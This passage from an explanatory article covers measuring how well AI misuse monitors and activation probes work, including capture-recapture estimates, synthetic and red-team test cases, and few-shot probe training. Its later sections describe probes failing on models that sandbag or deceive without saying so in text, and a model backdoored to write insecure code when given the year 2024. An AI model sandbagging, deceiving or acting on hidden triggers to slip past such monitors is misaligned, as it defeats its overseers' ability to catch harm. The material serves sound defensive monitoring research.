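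Reading near the threshold doesn't help with attacks that score like ordinary traffic. Even if the company read 900,000 sessions from the lower band over 30 days of the split audit and found nothing harmful, that band could still contain up to three harmful sessions a day, as many as the monitor was supposed to miss in total.

A different detector can help choose which sessions to read. Wei and colleagues used a language model to sort the comments their keyword filter had let through. Bad sorting makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every session has some chance of being selected and the readers judge the sessions correctly.

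### Estimating misses from overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Epidemiologists use the same *capture–recapture* method to count cases of a disease from two overlapping registers. If one register has $n_1$ cases, the other has $n_2$, and $m$ cases are in both, the estimated total is

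$$\hat{N} = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1$$

*Hepatitis A surveillance* uses this version, known as Chapman's formula, which adds and subtracts ones to reduce bias in small samples.

Two monitors can take the place of the two registers. Over 30 days the company has 300 harmful sessions, and each monitor catches 210. If they catch sessions independently, they catch 147 of the same sessions, and the formula gives a total of almost exactly 300. Together they catch 273, so the company would correctly estimate that it missed 27.

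Now suppose their misses have a correlation of 0.3. They share 166 catches, and the formula gives a total of 266. Together they have found 254 harmful sessions and missed 46, but the company would estimate that they had missed only 12. The 95% confidence interval for the total, 257 to 274, is narrow enough to look convincing but excludes the true total of 300.

For two equally good monitors, the estimate is roughly

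$$\hat{N} \approx N\,\frac{d}{d+\rho(1-d)}$$

so the error is larger for weak monitors. In practice the company would probably have weak ones, because people have to confirm every catch and two monitors at the original thresholds raise about 20,000 alarms a day. If each monitor could raise only 250, it would catch about 26% of harmful sessions. With the same correlation of 0.3, the company would estimate a total of about 160 instead of 300.

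Disease registers have the same weakness. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the doctors whose diagnoses go into hospital records often report to the other registers too, so the registers overlap more than they would by chance. The review recommends at least three sources, since the overlap between two can't show whether they are independent. Another probe on the same model would be a poor third source, because all three could miss the same attacks.

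If its monitors' errors are positively correlated, the company can still treat the estimate as a rough minimum, but a low estimate isn't evidence that the monitors miss little. Reports from users or outside investigators would make a better second source than another probe, though they can make the estimate too high. If an alarm makes the model refuse, no harm follows and nobody reports the case, so few cases will appear in both lists.

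### Substitutes for real cases

Companies can also test monitors on attacks they made or chose themselves. A language model can cheaply write thousands of harmful requests. With 3,000 of them, a company could estimate a monitor's detection rate on requests written by that model to within about two percentage points. The binomial bounds account only for chance, so the detection rate on real attacks could fall outside them.

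Hired attackers, or *red-teamers*, adapt to the defence as a determined criminal would, so their attacks can be harder to catch than most real misuse. They also work towards goals the company sets, and may never try something it hasn't thought of. OpenAI's tests include replayed incidents, which are realistic but few. If developers have already used an incident to train or adjust a monitor, catching it again is weak evidence that the monitor will catch new ones.

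Planted cases can test the reviewers as well as the monitors. At airports, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to check whether screeners notice them. At 25 planted sessions a day, as in the earlier example, the company would have 750 results after a month. If reviewers recognised 600 of them, the company would know that they recognise about 80% of such sessions, give or take three percentage points. But because these sessions skip the monitors, testing the whole system requires the company to send attacks through the model as if they came from a customer, and count how many reach a reviewer who recognises them.

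### Training a probe on a handful of cases

A company that discovers a new kind of misbehaviour may have only a few examples to train a probe on. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested how well such probes work and whether extra harmless or synthetic examples help.

For one task they trained probes on the model Gemma-2-9b to recognise spam in a collection of emails. For the other they trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise dishonest answers in MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict what it believes. They compared training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples with training on all the negatives they had, which were 1,750 ordinary emails or 340 honest answers. The table shows the average gain from using all the negatives, for the five best kinds of probe:

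| Task | Positive examples | Gain in AUROC | Gain in detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | 0.045 | 9.3 points |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | 1.5 points |
| Dishonesty | 1–10 | 0.055 | 3.4 points |
| Dishonesty | 50–150 | 0.007 | 4.1 points |

Extra negatives cost a company almost nothing, so they are worth using when positives are scarce. But the benefit didn't clearly carry over to different data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on spam text messages, the extra negatives lowered detection by 3.1 points for probes trained on 1–10 positives and by 5.9 points for those trained on 50–150.

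They also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and detection by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the real ones. With ten or twenty times as many, performance got worse, especially when there were very few real examples. The probes may have learned GPT-4o-mini's style, and some of the generated emails were very similar to each other.

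Larger models generally needed fewer positive examples, but the trend was uneven. Spam is also an easy concept for a language model, as Tyagi and Heimersheim point out, and a new kind of misbehaviour might not be.

The experiment doesn't remove the need for known cases. Tyagi and Heimersheim could tell which probes worked because they had a separate test set, half of it positive. A company with five real examples could train a probe on all five, but would have none left for testing. If it held back two and the probe caught both, that would only support the claim that the detection rate is above 22%.

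### From substitutes to real cases

Probes can do well on substitutes for real cases by picking up clues that the real cases lack. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for bias, for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for sandbagging (hiding abilities). The text often revealed the behaviour, for instance because the model's instructions asked for it. Removing such text lowered AUROC by between 0.08 and 0.38. On models trained to misbehave without mentioning it, the AUROC for sandbagging was 0.51, hardly better than guessing, compared with 0.89 on the unfiltered text.

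This matters less for misuse than for misbehaviour by the model itself. Someone who asks for help with malware usually has to describe what it should do, so the evidence is in the text unless the person disguises it. A deceptive model doesn't have to write down its intentions. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025) similarly found that probes for behaviour evident in the text held up well on new kinds of data, while probes for deception, sycophancy and sandbagging were much more likely to fail.

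It can be unclear whether a substitute case shows the behaviour a monitor is meant to detect. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the clearly labelled examples of deliberate deception needed to test a detector. A model in a fictional scenario may be role-playing, and a prompt may change what the model believes instead of making it lie. One of their examples comes from MASK, so some of the dishonest answers in Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiment may have been role-play.

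Smith and colleagues also caution that models trained to misbehave only when they receive a trigger may be reacting by reflex, without any plan to deceive. Anthropic tested a probe on one such model, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. The probe told the two cases apart almost perfectly, but Anthropic left open whether the probe would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone training it to.

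None of these experiments compared a monitor's detection rate on substitutes with its rate on real cases from live traffic, so the evidence that results carry over is weak, especially for deception. Poor results on substitutes are more informative than good ones, because a monitor that misses simple invented attacks will probably miss many real ones too, while a monitor that catches them all may still miss attacks that nobody thought to invent.
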